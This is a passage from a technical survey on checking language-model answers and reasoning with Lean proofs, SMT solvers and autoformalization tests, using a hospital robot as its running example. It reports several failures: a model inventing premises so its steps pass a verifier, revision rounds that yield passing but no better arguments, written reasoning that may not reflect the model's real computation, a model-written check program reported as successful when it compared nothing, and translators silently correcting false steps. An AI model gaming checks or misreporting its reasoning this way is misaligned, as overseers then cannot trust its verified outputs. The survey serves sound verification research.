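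The fairest comparison for EG-VAR is with the 114 correct answers from the same queries without a proof. EG-VAR's six additional correct answers are due at least partly to the supplied goals. One question asked which "time" had the lowest local magnitude. The model without a proof answered 08:36, but the reference answer was a date, which the formal goal had specified. Another question asked for the difference in total goals between the top-scoring forward and the top-scoring midfielder. The model without a proof answered 6 instead of 7. When Sonnet later wrote the formal goal itself, it used the column for league goals, and Lean accepted a proof of the same wrong answer.

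Another of these six questions shows that a verified answer can be plainly false. It asked for the total population of regions where the Manchu share exceeds a threshold. EG-VAR's certified answer, which Ren counts as correct, was 3,123,625,869. The Manchu live mainly in China, which has about 1.4 billion people, so its regions cannot total three billion. Perhaps the table includes subtotal rows and the lift treats every row as a region. The model without a proof answered 153,259,452, which is possible.

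The altered tables raise a similar problem. In one, Ren changed Egypt's population to 12 and left Yemen's at about 25 million. Sonnet looked up both numbers and still answered that Egypt was larger, even when the question began "According to the table below". EG-VAR certified Yemen as larger. A robot should follow the order table even if the model predicts something else, because a model can't learn today's orders from its training. But a population of 12 for Egypt is a good reason to suspect the table, and a safer system would run a check or lower the grade of the evidence when the model's answer conflicts with the table.

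The tests with altered tables were small. Before the test with large changes, Ren predicted that the model would override the tool's results in at least three of five subject areas. Ren reports that it did so in only one, and this result led to the test with small changes. Haiku, the weaker model, always followed the table when it had tools, so the proof did not improve its score.

### Results when the model writes the goal

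A deployed agent isn't given formal goals, so Ren repeated the test with the language model writing the goal for each of the 120 questions. The lifts still came from the earlier pipeline.

| Outcome | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| Different answer under another defensible reading | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Error in the benchmark | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Formalization error | 3.3% | 1.7% |
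| Abstention after Lean rejected the proof | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| No usable goal, or attempts ran out | 4.2% | 0.0% |

With Sonnet, EG-VAR answered 101 questions correctly, compared with 114 for a baseline that had the same tools but did not require a proof and could not abstain. EG-VAR gave no answer to eight questions. Of the 112 it answered, four were clear formalization errors and five rested on a different reading of the question. The baseline gave six wrong answers. On these questions, requiring a proof reduced the number of questions answered but did not clearly reduce the number of wrong answers. The requirement did produce a formal goal and a list of axioms that a person could inspect when an answer looked odd.

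The Opus figures need more caution. They appear to come from running Opus only on the nine questions where Sonnet had made a formalization error or failed to finish, and keeping Sonnet's results for the other 111. Opus could therefore only match or improve on Sonnet's score. In a full run, Opus might have made mistakes that Sonnet did not.

In one of Sonnet's errors, the formal goal for a question about mountain peaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo omitted the country. The model's notes incorrectly described the goal as including it. A simple program that compared the notes with the goal would have caught this error, but not a condition missing from both.

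### Proof that a program ran, and statements attached to data

The word "attested" somewhat overstates what EG-VAR provides, because the runtime writes each observation as an ordinary line of Lean, without a digital signature. An auditor can rerun Lean and confirm that the conclusion follows from `obs0`, but must trust the log's record that the query returned "open". Ren describes two projects that address this problem. *Attestable Audits* uses protected hardware to sign a record that an approved program ran on approved data. *Proofs of Autonomy* uses cryptography to link an agent's actions to a record of its network traffic. Neither kind of record shows that the program's output is true. Such records combine well with EG-VAR, since the hospital could run the query on protected hardware and use the signed result as a premise.

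For single lookups, a simpler check than Lean may be enough. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that a language model tag each number in its answer with the identifier of a stored value. The display software compares the number with the stored value and marks it as verified only if they match under a stated rule, such as equality after rounding. A number without a tag gets no mark, and the model cannot create the mark itself. But the software compares only numbers, so a model could write that the Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2023, tag the number with the identifier of the 2024 value, and still get the mark if the values match.

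Other proposals attach formal material to whole answers. *From Prompts to Proof Obligations* calls for a "formal sidecar" that specifies the exact proposition, the source, the permitted evidence, what remains to be proved and when the system must abstain. Ren expects data providers to publish such material eventually. The supplier of the hospital's order system could then ship a formal definition of "open" with the software, so each hospital would not have to guess what the word means, although a ward might still use it differently.

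In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher propose that AI systems deliver evidence suited to each field. To show that 474,397,531 is prime, their example system supplies a certificate that anyone can check by arithmetic, followed by a proof in Lean, and neither needs outside data. For a court case, it supplies a graph of arguments and a program to check the graph. The program printed in the paper outputs a message that the order of the briefs is consistent, but never compares their dates. The language model that wrote it then reported the check as successful. If an agent had recorded this output as an attested premise, the record would have correctly stated what the program returned, but the premise would still have lacked support.

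### Abstention and the stale order

EG-VAR is designed to give no answer when the model cannot complete a proof, as happens when a table has no lift for the kind of claim in question. Ren reports one such case in which the same tools, used without a proof, gave an answer that happened to be right. Abstaining loses lucky answers like that one, as well as answers that the system could have supported with one more query.

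*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) measured how blocking unjustified conclusions affects an agent's performance. The system fixes in advance which combinations of checks justify each conclusion, so an agent cannot relax the requirements after a check fails. A separate program refuses any conclusion that the recorded checks do not justify. On 480 tasks built from public records, an agent that was only shown the requirements reported unjustified conclusions in 26.7% of cases, and PRIME reported none. But with refusal alone, the average score for justified conclusions was only 30.1 out of 100. Telling the agent which checks could still succeed raised the score to 45.5, and running those checks automatically raised it to 59.2, the maximum possible on these tasks. A justified conclusion can still be false, but only if the requirements or the check results are wrong.

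The robot's rules could likewise let it treat an order as current after a fresh database query or after a nurse confirms the order at a ward terminal. If the database does not respond, the robot can ask a nurse to confirm instead of waiting at the door.

A stale order may still get through if the lifts are too generous. Suppose the ward issued order 4127 at 10:00 for thirty minutes, and nobody has closed it by 10:40. The status is still "open", so `lift_status` would certify the order. A better lift also requires the time of issue:

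```lean
axiom Issued : (order time : Nat) → Claim

axiom lift_current (order issued time : Nat) :
    Evidence .verified (Stored order "status" "open" time) →
    Evidence .verified (Issued order issued) →
    time ≤ issued + 30 →
    Evidence .verified (Stands order time)
```

At 10:17 the model must prove that 617 ≤ 630, which is easy. At 10:40 it would have to prove that 640 ≤ 630, which is impossible, so the robot abstains. For this to work, the engineers must remove `lift_status`, because otherwise the model could use that instead.

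The order can also change after the query. `order_stands` concerns only 10:17, so if the robot reaches the corridor at 10:25, it needs a new query and a new proof.

A cancellation made by telephone and never entered in the table is harder to handle. At 10:25 the status is still "open", the order is less than thirty minutes old, and even a fresh query leads to a verified but false conclusion. The hospital could make the lift true by definition by ruling that a cancellation takes effect only once it is in the table, but the robot would still deliver something the ward no longer wants. If unrecorded cancellations are common, the rules should require a nurse's confirmation as well as the query.

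## Checking a language model's written reasoning step by step

A query returns a stored value, but a language model that reads the hospital's instruction sheet usually answers in prose. Asked whether the robot may enter corridor 7, it might write:

> It is 21:00. Visiting hours ended at 20:00. Robots may use the corridor outside visiting hours. So the robot may enter.

A language model's written reasoning is called a *chain of thought*. Several recent systems check it by splitting the text into steps, having a language model translate each step into a formula, and using a solver to test whether the formula follows from what is already established. The text often leaves premises unstated, so many steps do not follow as written. The system must then either supply the missing premise or reject the step. Supplying premises lets more reasoning pass, but passing is then weaker evidence that the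 original reasoning was sound.

In two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, the language model only translated the problem into logic, and a solver or prover worked out the answer. Logic-LM returned the solver's error messages to the model so it could repair its translation, while LINC translated each problem several times and took the most common answer. This works well for puzzles that state all their premises, but questions about medicine or law often depend on facts the text leaves out.

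### How VeriCoT checks a step

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, check reasoning that the model has already written. Their system keeps a growing set 𝓕 of accepted formulas, which is empty at the start, and handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula F. If the existing vocabulary cannot express the step, the model may add new names. If translation keeps failing, the verdict is *untranslatable*.
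2. Z3, an SMT solver, tests whether 𝓕 entails ¬F. If it does, the verdict is *contradiction*.
3. Z3 tests whether 𝓕 entails F. If it does, the step passes and F joins 𝓕.
4. Otherwise, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. The system discards any that conflict with 𝓕. If 𝓕 and the remaining premises entail F, the step passes, and the premises and F join 𝓕. If not, the verdict is *ungrounded*.

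The reasoning as a whole passes only if every step does.

In Feng and colleagues' main example, a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. The model's first step restates the facts about Charlie:

> F₁: birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)

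Nothing is established yet, so the system takes an identical premise from the question. The second step claims that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This does not follow from his year of birth until the system adds a premise from common sense, P₂:

> F₂: age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18
>
> P₂: ∀x ∀y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x))

The third step claims that anyone who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. The document contains a more general rule, which becomes P₃:

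> F₃: ∀x (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x))
>
> P₃: ∀x (age(x, 2023) < 21 ∧ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x))

Everyone who is at most 18 is under 21, so P₃ entails F₃. The last step, Qualifies(charlie), then follows without any new premise.

Feng and colleagues add that P₂ would contradict the second step if that step were that Charlie is 15 or younger. This is a mistake, because P₂ only requires him to be at most 18, and a boy of 14 satisfies both limits. The right verdict would be "ungrounded". A claim that he is 19 would contradict P₂.

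VeriCoT's appendix shows its verdicts on real output. In a puzzle about animals, the model wrote that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another. VeriCoT labeled this claim "ungrounded", and it was false, because a rabbit also eats a dog in the puzzle. In a tax case, the model wrote that there might be "jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT could not translate this because its formulas cannot express that something is merely possible.

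### Pass rates and correct answers

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2, a model from 2024, on three benchmarks. ProofWriter contains small puzzles with explicit facts and rules, BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts, and LegalBench-SARA contains questions about US tax law. They define precision as the share of cases that passed in which the final answer was correct. The last column below is derived from their overall accuracy figures of 75.8%, 81.4% and 80.0%.

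| Benchmark | Pass rate | Correct answers among passes (precision) | Correct answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| LegalBench-SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer, which is true for the puzzles but not for the biomedical questions, where answers that failed the check were almost as likely to be right as those that passed. Only about 86 of the 340 biomedical answers passed, so the precision is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, and the small difference could be due to chance. The tax result is based on even fewer passes, about 55. Precision also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, since a right answer reached by a bad argument counts as a success.

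When reasoning fails, the system can show the model the verdicts and have it try again. One such round raised the pass rates to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but overall accuracy changed by less than two points on each benchmark. The model had mostly found arguments that pass without improving its answers. In the tax case, it deleted the remark about jurisdiction.

The conference version of *VERICOT* (2026) uses the same Claude model for these tests. Its new results come from training a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with VeriCoT's verdicts as part of the reward. This raised accuracy by about one point over rewarding correct answers alone. A current model would probably translate more steps successfully, but it might also be better at inventing plausible premises, so the effect on precision is hard to predict.

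### Premises generated to make a step follow

Without generated premises, VeriCoT's pass rates fall to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Nearly all of its coverage therefore depends on premises that a language model generates to support the step being checked.

In the tax case, one step claimed that a section of the tax code covers all agricultural labour. The model supplied this premise and labelled it "commonsense":

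> ∀p (PerformsAgriculturalLabour(p) → CoveredBySection(p))

The formula for the step contains exactly the same statement. The solver confirmed that the statement follows from itself, and the step passed.

A generated premise can be more dangerous when it is plausible. Suppose the translation of the hospital's visiting-hours rule includes the exception for moving beds. Then the step "so the robot may enter" does not follow from the time alone. A model prompted for a supporting premise might generate "staff do not move beds in the evening". This is usually true and conflicts with nothing established, so the step passes. A system that did not add the premise would have shown that a fact was missing, and the robot could have checked for a bed.

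To catch bad premises, VeriCoT can use another language-model prompt as a judge. For a premise attributed to the source text, the judge assesses whether the text supports it. For a premise from common sense, the judge assesses only whether it is acceptable in context. Feng and colleagues report the share of premises that met each test:

| Judge's test | ProofWriter | BioASQ | LegalBench-SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
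| The text supports the premise | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| The commonsense premise is acceptable | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| The step needs the commonsense premise | 77.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

The judge rated about one in eight biomedical premises attributed to the text as unsupported by it, and about one in six commonsense premises in the tax cases as unacceptable. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the premises. If that model labels a claim about the tax code "commonsense", the claim is not compared with the tax code.

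Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT cannot guarantee that the premises or the original text are correct. They respond that it makes hidden premises explicit, so users can concentrate on judging the premises instead of having to find them. This helps a lawyer who has an hour to read a list of ten premises, but it does not help a robot at a door, because nobody reads the list before the robot moves.

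Testing premises for consistency helps less than one might expect. One of the biomedical questions asks whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. VeriCoT rejected the model's first argument because it sent large molecules through pores that admit only small ones. Feng and colleagues present the revised argument as verified, but its premises include these four:

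- Cx43 channels are connexin hemichannels.
- Cx43 channels let macromolecules through.
- Connexin hemichannels admit only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons.
- Macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

These premises can all be true only if there are no Cx43 channels or no macromolecules. The solver finds them consistent because they don't require both to exist. The original conflict remains, but the new argument no longer includes a particular molecule that would reveal it.

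One alternative is to require a source for every premise. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) describes a system that links each extracted claim to a passage in the problem. Its automatic repair procedures are fixed in advance, and one of them removes unsupported rules that the model has introduced. In the hospital, such a system could not add a premise about beds in the evening unless the instruction sheet contained one.

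### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a checker that works from rules approved in advance. It turns a customer's written guidelines into a *policy*, which AWS describes as a set of typed variables and logical rules. The software displays the rules in ordinary language so that people without training in logic can correct them, then checks a language model's answers against the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* announces a tool that proposes changes to the rules when a test fails. These changes could fit the rules to the tests, as VeriCoT fits premises to steps, but in AWS's system a person must approve each one.

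The product's best-known figure is 99%. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026), Cook says the checks can "verify accuracy by up to 99%". AWS's announcement applies the figure only to unambiguous translations into logic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), which presents the research behind the product, reports over 99% "soundness" on datasets the system was not trained on.

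This "soundness" is a measured frequency, not a theorem. A high value means the system rarely declares a text logically valid when it is not. To achieve this, the system can translate the same text several times and test whether the resulting formulas are logically equivalent. The 99% does not count valid answers the system fails to confirm, or measure whether the customer's policy is right, for instance whether the hospital's policy includes the exception for beds.

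### Solver checks combined with model judgments

*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026), a later system from several of the VeriCoT researchers, splits an answer into small claims. A solver checks the logical claims, and a group of language models assesses those that depend on common sense. The system combines the results into one score, so a high score may reflect proof, agreement among models, or both. A user who needs a guarantee has to know which claims the solver checked.

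VERGE also locates errors more precisely than a simple "fail" would. If the claims conflict, it looks for a *minimal correction subset*, a set of claims whose removal makes the rest consistent, with no claim removed unnecessarily. Suppose an answer contains three claims: the ward issued an order at 10:00, orders last thirty minutes, and the order is still current at 10:40. Removing any one of them restores consistency. The solver can therefore narrow the error down to these three claims, but someone has to check the records to find the false one.

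Singh and colleagues report that repeated checking and revision improved GPT-OSS-120B's performance on reasoning benchmarks by an average of 18.7% over a single attempt. This figure doesn't measure how often the checker passes an answer or how reliable a pass is.

*VeryTrace* (2026) divides the work similarly. It rewrites reasoning as a program in a special-purpose language, checks the quantities mechanically, and has a language model run structured audits of content that is hard to formalize.

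### Reasoning about program code

Code is a promising subject for these methods because, unlike an instruction sheet, it has an exact meaning. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, check an agent's explanations of code. A language model extracts the agent's claims as formal facts, and the explanation is correct if two implications hold:

> CodeSemantics ⇒ AgentClaims
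>
> AgentClaims ⇒ VerificationCondition

An agent's claims about code must be true and must be enough to answer the question. For example, an agent may say that reading the item at position `index` in a list is safe because the program first checks that `index` is less than the list's length. The claim about the check is true, but it doesn't show that the read is safe, since `index` could be negative.

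Sistla and colleagues tested only the second implication. Their method validated the agent's explanation for 13 of 20 errors involving uninitialized variables, and it caught 6 of the agent's 8 wrong judgments about whether two programs were equivalent. They left comparing the agent's claims with the code to future work. That comparison matters because in one case the agent wrongly assumed, from their names, that the functions `has_value` and `IsEmpty` always return opposite results. Program-analysis tools could test many such claims against the code, but the hospital has no comparable tool for testing a claim about what a nurse meant.

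### Strict checking without a proof assistant

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) also divides reasoning into steps but uses neither formulas nor a solver. A language-model agent rewrites each step of a mathematical proof in more detail and lists separately the statements from the proof, the outside results, and the trivial background facts that the step relies on. Every outside result needs a proof or a precise citation. The agent marks a step as flawed only if it can point to a specific error, and otherwise leaves a doubtful step open. A proof passes only when the agent has verified every step.

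Sun tested the agent on 21 research-level proofs. It accepted 8 of the 11 valid proofs and rejected all 10 invalid ones. One of the valid proofs it rejected relied on a convention that groups of a certain kind are linear, meaning that matrices can represent their members. Experts in the field take this for granted, but the agent lacked the convention and did not add it as an assumption. VeriCoT would have prompted a model to supply it. The strictness that led Sun's agent to reject this proof also blocks invented assumptions.

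There is little evidence that the three headings themselves help. A simpler version, which checked one sentence at a time without them, also got 18 of 21 proofs right, accepting 9 valid ones and rejecting 9 invalid ones. A checker that wrongly accepts one flawed proof in ten would still reject ten out of ten about 35% of the time. Sun reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when simply prompted to find flaws or gaps, but suspects that it had been trained on public discussions of these problems. The model behind Sun's agent may have seen them too, although Sun discarded runs whose logs showed such exposure.

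### Coverage against precision

These systems measure different things, so their figures do not form a ranking:

| System | How much passes | How reliable a pass is |
|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT | 45.2%, 25.3% and 15.2% of answers | 94.1%, 84.3% and 87.0% have the correct final answer |
| Amazon's checks | Not part of the 99% figure | Over 99% "soundness", relative to the policy |
| VERGE | Not measured by the 18.7% gain | Not measured by the 18.7% gain |
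| Sistla and colleagues, variable errors | 13 of 20 explanations | Claims not compared with the code |
| Sistla and colleagues, equivalence | Not given by the 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 wrong judgments escaped |
| Sun | 8 of 11 valid proofs | All 8 accepted proofs were valid |

A wrong pass can injure someone, while a low pass rate is only a nuisance if the robot can wait or call a nurse. The hospital should therefore prefer rules approved in advance and a checker that rejects a step when a premise is missing. It should also measure the figures in both columns on its own instruction sheets, because results on tidy text are a poor guide to performance on rules full of exceptions. VeriCoT's pass rate on tax law was a third of its rate on puzzles.

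### What a pass shows about the text and the model

A pass shows that the formulas follow from the premises, provided that the solver is right. Whether the text's own argument is valid depends on the translation as well. In the puzzle about animals, the model's last step was that the mouse visits the rabbit. The appendix to the conference version translates it as:

> (Big(mouse) ∧ ∀a (Big(a) → Visits(a, rabbit))) → Visits(mouse, rabbit)

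This formula is true whatever the animals do, because the conclusion only has to hold *if* the mouse is big and big animals visit the rabbit. It would pass even in a puzzle where the mouse does not visit the rabbit. Here the premises do support the conclusion, but the check on this step did not establish that. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) develops an approach that tries formulas on concrete cases, which could reveal the mismatch.

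Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) warn in *NSF-CoT* that a language model's written steps may not match what it used to choose its answer. This can happen even when the argument is valid and its translation is perfect, because the model computes each word from large arrays of numbers and nothing forces its sentences to describe that computation. For instance, a model might favour "enter" because most delivery records in its training data end with the robot entering, and then write a correct argument about visiting hours.

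Researchers have to look inside the model to study its computation. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for signs of faulty reasoning in the model's internal activity. They also corrected some faulty reasoning by changing individual features, which are patterns in that activity. These corrections are evidence that the features affect the reasoning, and checking the written text could not provide such evidence.

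For a single decision at the door, the robot may enter if the premises are true and the argument is valid, even if the model's choice of "enter" did not depend on that argument. The model's actual reasons matter when the hospital wants to predict its later decisions. Even after a hundred accepted explanations that cite visiting hours, the model's decisions may not depend on visiting hours, so the hospital still has to check the next explanation.

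## Testing whether the formal statement means what the text says

Suppose the hospital's instruction sheet contains the sentence "Do not enter when occupied unless called." Before the robot can reason with this sentence, a language model has to translate it into a formula, a task known as *autoformalization*. The translation is *faithful* if the formula means the same as the sentence. Faithfulness can't be proved, because a solver can only prove that two formulas are equivalent, and turning the sentence into a formula for comparison would produce another translation to check. Engineers can test a translation, but most tests are better at showing that it is wrong than that it is right.

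### One instruction, three translations

Here are two reasonable translations of the sentence:

> **Ban only:** Occupied ∧ ¬Called → ¬MayEnter
>
> **Ban and permission:** Occupied → (MayEnter ↔ Called)

Both translations forbid the robot to enter an occupied corridor without a call. They disagree about only one of the eight combinations of true and false, in which the corridor is occupied, a nurse has called the robot, and it may not enter. "Ban only" allows this combination because a call lifts this ban but another rule may still keep the robot out. "Ban and permission" excludes it because a call is enough to let the robot in. If a nurse calls while staff are moving a bed, the rule about beds keeps the robot waiting under "ban only" but contradicts "ban and permission". People use "unless" in both ways, so the sentence alone does not settle which translation is right.

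A model could also write something that nobody would mean. The robot may enter if the corridor is free, *or* if it is occupied and a nurse has called. If the model lists these alternatives as separate hypotheses, the theorem requires both at once:

```lean
theorem enter_if_called (Occupied Called MayEnter : Prop)
    (free : ¬Occupied)
    (exception : Occupied ∧ Called) :
    MayEnter :=
  absurd exception.left free
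```

`absurd` takes a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation, and returns a proof of anything. No corridor is both free and occupied, so the hypotheses can never both be true, and the theorem is *vacuous*. The same last line would also prove `¬MayEnter` or 1 = 0. Lean accepts the theorem, and if the robot's software asserted both hypotheses as axioms, the robot could prove that it may enter any corridor at any time.

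### A procedure for testing a translation

The following tests run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. Type-check the formula. This catches a corridor where an order belongs, but all three translations above pass. Even a misspelling can pass, because Lean's "auto-implicit" feature turns an undeclared name such as `Ocupied` into a new variable. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, recommend switching the feature off.
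2. Test for vacuity. A solver can look for a situation in which all the hypotheses are true. If a proof already exists, engineers can use a method from Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, who replace the conclusion with a meaningless statement and run the proof again. If it still passes, the hypotheses probably contradict each other. This catches `enter_if_called` but misses hypotheses that are consistent and yet never true in this hospital.
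3. Search for counterexamples. A program looks for values that make the hypotheses true and the conclusion false. This catches false theorems but not true theorems about the wrong thing. An instruction is neither true nor false, so for the robot's rules the engineers would instead have a solver look for a situation in which the rules permit something known to be dangerous.
4. Try concrete cases. For an equation, Mei and Douglas's software computes both sides at sample points. For the robot, a nurse can decide what should happen in each of the eight combinations, which immediately separates "ban only" from "ban and permission". Errors in cases that nobody tries go unnoticed.
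5. Translate the formula back into English. One model describes the formula without seeing the code's comments, and another compares the description with the source. This can catch a dropped exception. It can miss a contradiction, as happened with a theorem of Mei and Douglas's about the zeros of certain functions, whose back-translation a model judged faithful although the hypotheses were contradictory.
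6. Compare independent translations. A solver tests whether they are equivalent and, if not, returns a case in which they differ. This catches ambiguity but misses any error that the translations share.
7. Have an expert read the formula beside the text. A careful expert can catch any kind of error, but reading is slow and experts make mistakes too.

A formula is worth testing on concrete cases even when it looks obviously right. The rule `lift_current`, which certifies the robot's orders, requires `time ≤ issued + 30`, with both times in minutes after midnight. It type-checks, its hypotheses are consistent, and "at most thirty minutes after the order was issued" is a natural back-translation. But suppose a ward issues an order at 23:00 and nobody closes it. At 09:00 the next day, `issued` is 1,380 and `time` is 540. Since 540 ≤ 1,410, the rule certifies an order that is ten hours old. Counting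 minutes from a fixed date instead of midnight removes the error.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Researchers compare programs that write proofs by running them on benchmarks, in which each problem pairs an English text with a Lean statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five of these benchmarks and their later versions, a total of 13 datasets with 10,318 problems. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, for instance that a denominator might be zero. For 398 findings, the checkers produced a machine-verifiable certificate of the fault. Half of these are axioms in the files of a single benchmark, ProverBench. The axioms would let a program cite what it is supposed to prove, but they are faults in the benchmark's construction rather than mistranslations. The datasets also overlap, so neither total gives an error rate.

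The individual faults show how easily a translation goes wrong. In one problem, M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to show that N contains every number in M and at least one other. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so for b = 1 and b = 3 the second formula gives 5 instead of 2. The number 2 is then in M but not in N, which makes the formal statement false even though the original claim is true. Another problem assumes that an infinite word repeats after p letters and after no smaller number of letters. Zero is a smaller number, and every word repeats after zero letters, so no word meets the assumption and the theorem is vacuous.

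Such faults can make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and ran two proving programs on both versions. Neither program solved any of the originals, but one solved 3 of the corrected statements and the other solved 2. A formal statement weaker than the text can instead raise scores. The AI system Aristotle solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the formal statement.

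Language models can help find mismatches between text and formula, but they raise many false alarms. In a test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known mismatches. Only 24% of its reports were correct, so a reviewer would have to read about four reports to find one real mismatch.

Reviewers can also be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is a textbook exercise about finite-dimensional vector spaces. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", so it does depart from the text. They state that the theorem needs this condition, but it is true for all vector spaces given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms.

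### Translators that correct what they translate

The robot's software can catch errors in written reasoning only if the translator preserves them. If the translator turns a false step into a true formula, the checker approves a step that nobody wrote. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this *silent correction*. It calls the reverse, in which a correct step becomes a false formula, *error induction*, and any other change of meaning *semantic drift*.

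To measure the first two, they took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had checked and had GPT-5.2 alter each step to make it false. Three language models judged that 97.8% of the alterations had worked. Eight translators then turned both versions of each step into Lean, and a proving program tried to prove or refute the translations. If the program proved the translation of an altered step, the translator had silently corrected the error.

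All four small models trained specifically for translation silently corrected many errors. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did so most often on the three harder of the four problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected errors much less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training causes the problem, because developers fine-tune such translators to produce correct Lean.

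In one case, a step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5 had its correct value, 45, changed to 51. The translator Kimina made x a real number when it formalized the correct step, but a natural number when it formalized the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version of the false step was vacuously true, which a vacuity test would have caught.

The method does not measure semantic drift, because a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. The proving program also fails to settle some formulas, and the benchmark does not count these as errors, so the rate of unfaithful translation is probably higher than the benchmark reports.

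Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) studied whole proofs in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*. They made 2,637 small edits, each changing a number or symbol or deleting the justification for a step, and had seven models translate the edited proofs into Lean 4. For example, in a solution of 2x + 3 = 17, an edit might change the line 2x = 14 to 2x = 16, and a faithful translation would keep the 16. Leaving out unclear cases, five of the models kept an edited number or symbol in the proof 6.3% of the time on average. The two systems built to translate proofs, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, kept it 41.8% and 26.1% of the time. In one proof, an edit changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", and ProofBridge still wrote 2².

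Wording also affected translation accuracy. On one set of problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 correctly translated 1.2% of the original proofs and 12.7% after another model had paraphrased them without changing the mathematics.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best translators in Cornish and colleagues' test, but in Gui and colleagues' test it undid more than 90% of the edits to numbers and symbols in proofs. This is probably because Cornish and colleagues asked only for a formal statement, whereas Gui and colleagues asked for a complete proof that Lean would accept, and a model cannot prove a false step without changing it. The hospital should therefore have one model translate the instruction sheet and have the proofs written separately, so that the need for a proof cannot influence the translation.

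### Round trips through Texas law

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests the translation of legal rules into formulas, using 150 rules from the Texas traffic code and 77 from the state's wildlife code. A language model translates each rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. The solver Z3 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a model identifies the step that went wrong and repeats it with an explanation of the error, up to three times.

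Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed without repairs, depending on the model and the legal code, and between 79% and 86% passed with them. To test whether passing was informative, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small separate model compare each original rule with its back-translation. When their counts are pooled, that model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory for 15% of the rules that passed after repair and 31% of those that failed. The figure for passing rules was also 15% before the repairs, so repairing the translations until they agreed did not make a pass less reliable. However, the comparison model is imprecise on legal text, so these percentages are not error rates.

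One researcher also read 25 formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts, and judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful. The other four each had only one wrong detail. This sample is too small to show that passing formulas are more likely to be faithful, but it suggests that many failures are false alarms, since the mistake may be in the back-translation or the new formula rather than the original.

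None of the repair methods could fix 26 of the rules, and exceptions were one recurring cause. When a rule suspended a duty under some condition, such as "unless called", the back-translation sometimes restated the exception as a positive rule, and the new formula then reversed its meaning.

### Mechanical checks on a mathematical handbook

Mei and Douglas are translating the *Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, an online handbook from the US standards institute NIST, into Lean. Their method accepts a statement only if a language model judges it faithful, its back-translation also passes, and neither the numerical check nor the vacuity check fails. They compared this combination with single language models on statements already labelled correct or incorrect. One test set came from the handbook and another from the benchmark ProofNet:

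| Method | Handbook: wrong among accepted | Handbook: correct but flagged | ProofNet: wrong among accepted | ProofNet: correct but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All checks combined | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 45.1% | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 17.6% | 26 of 176 (14.8%) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 72 of 232 (31.0%) | 12.1% | 44 of 206 (21.4%) | 0.6% |

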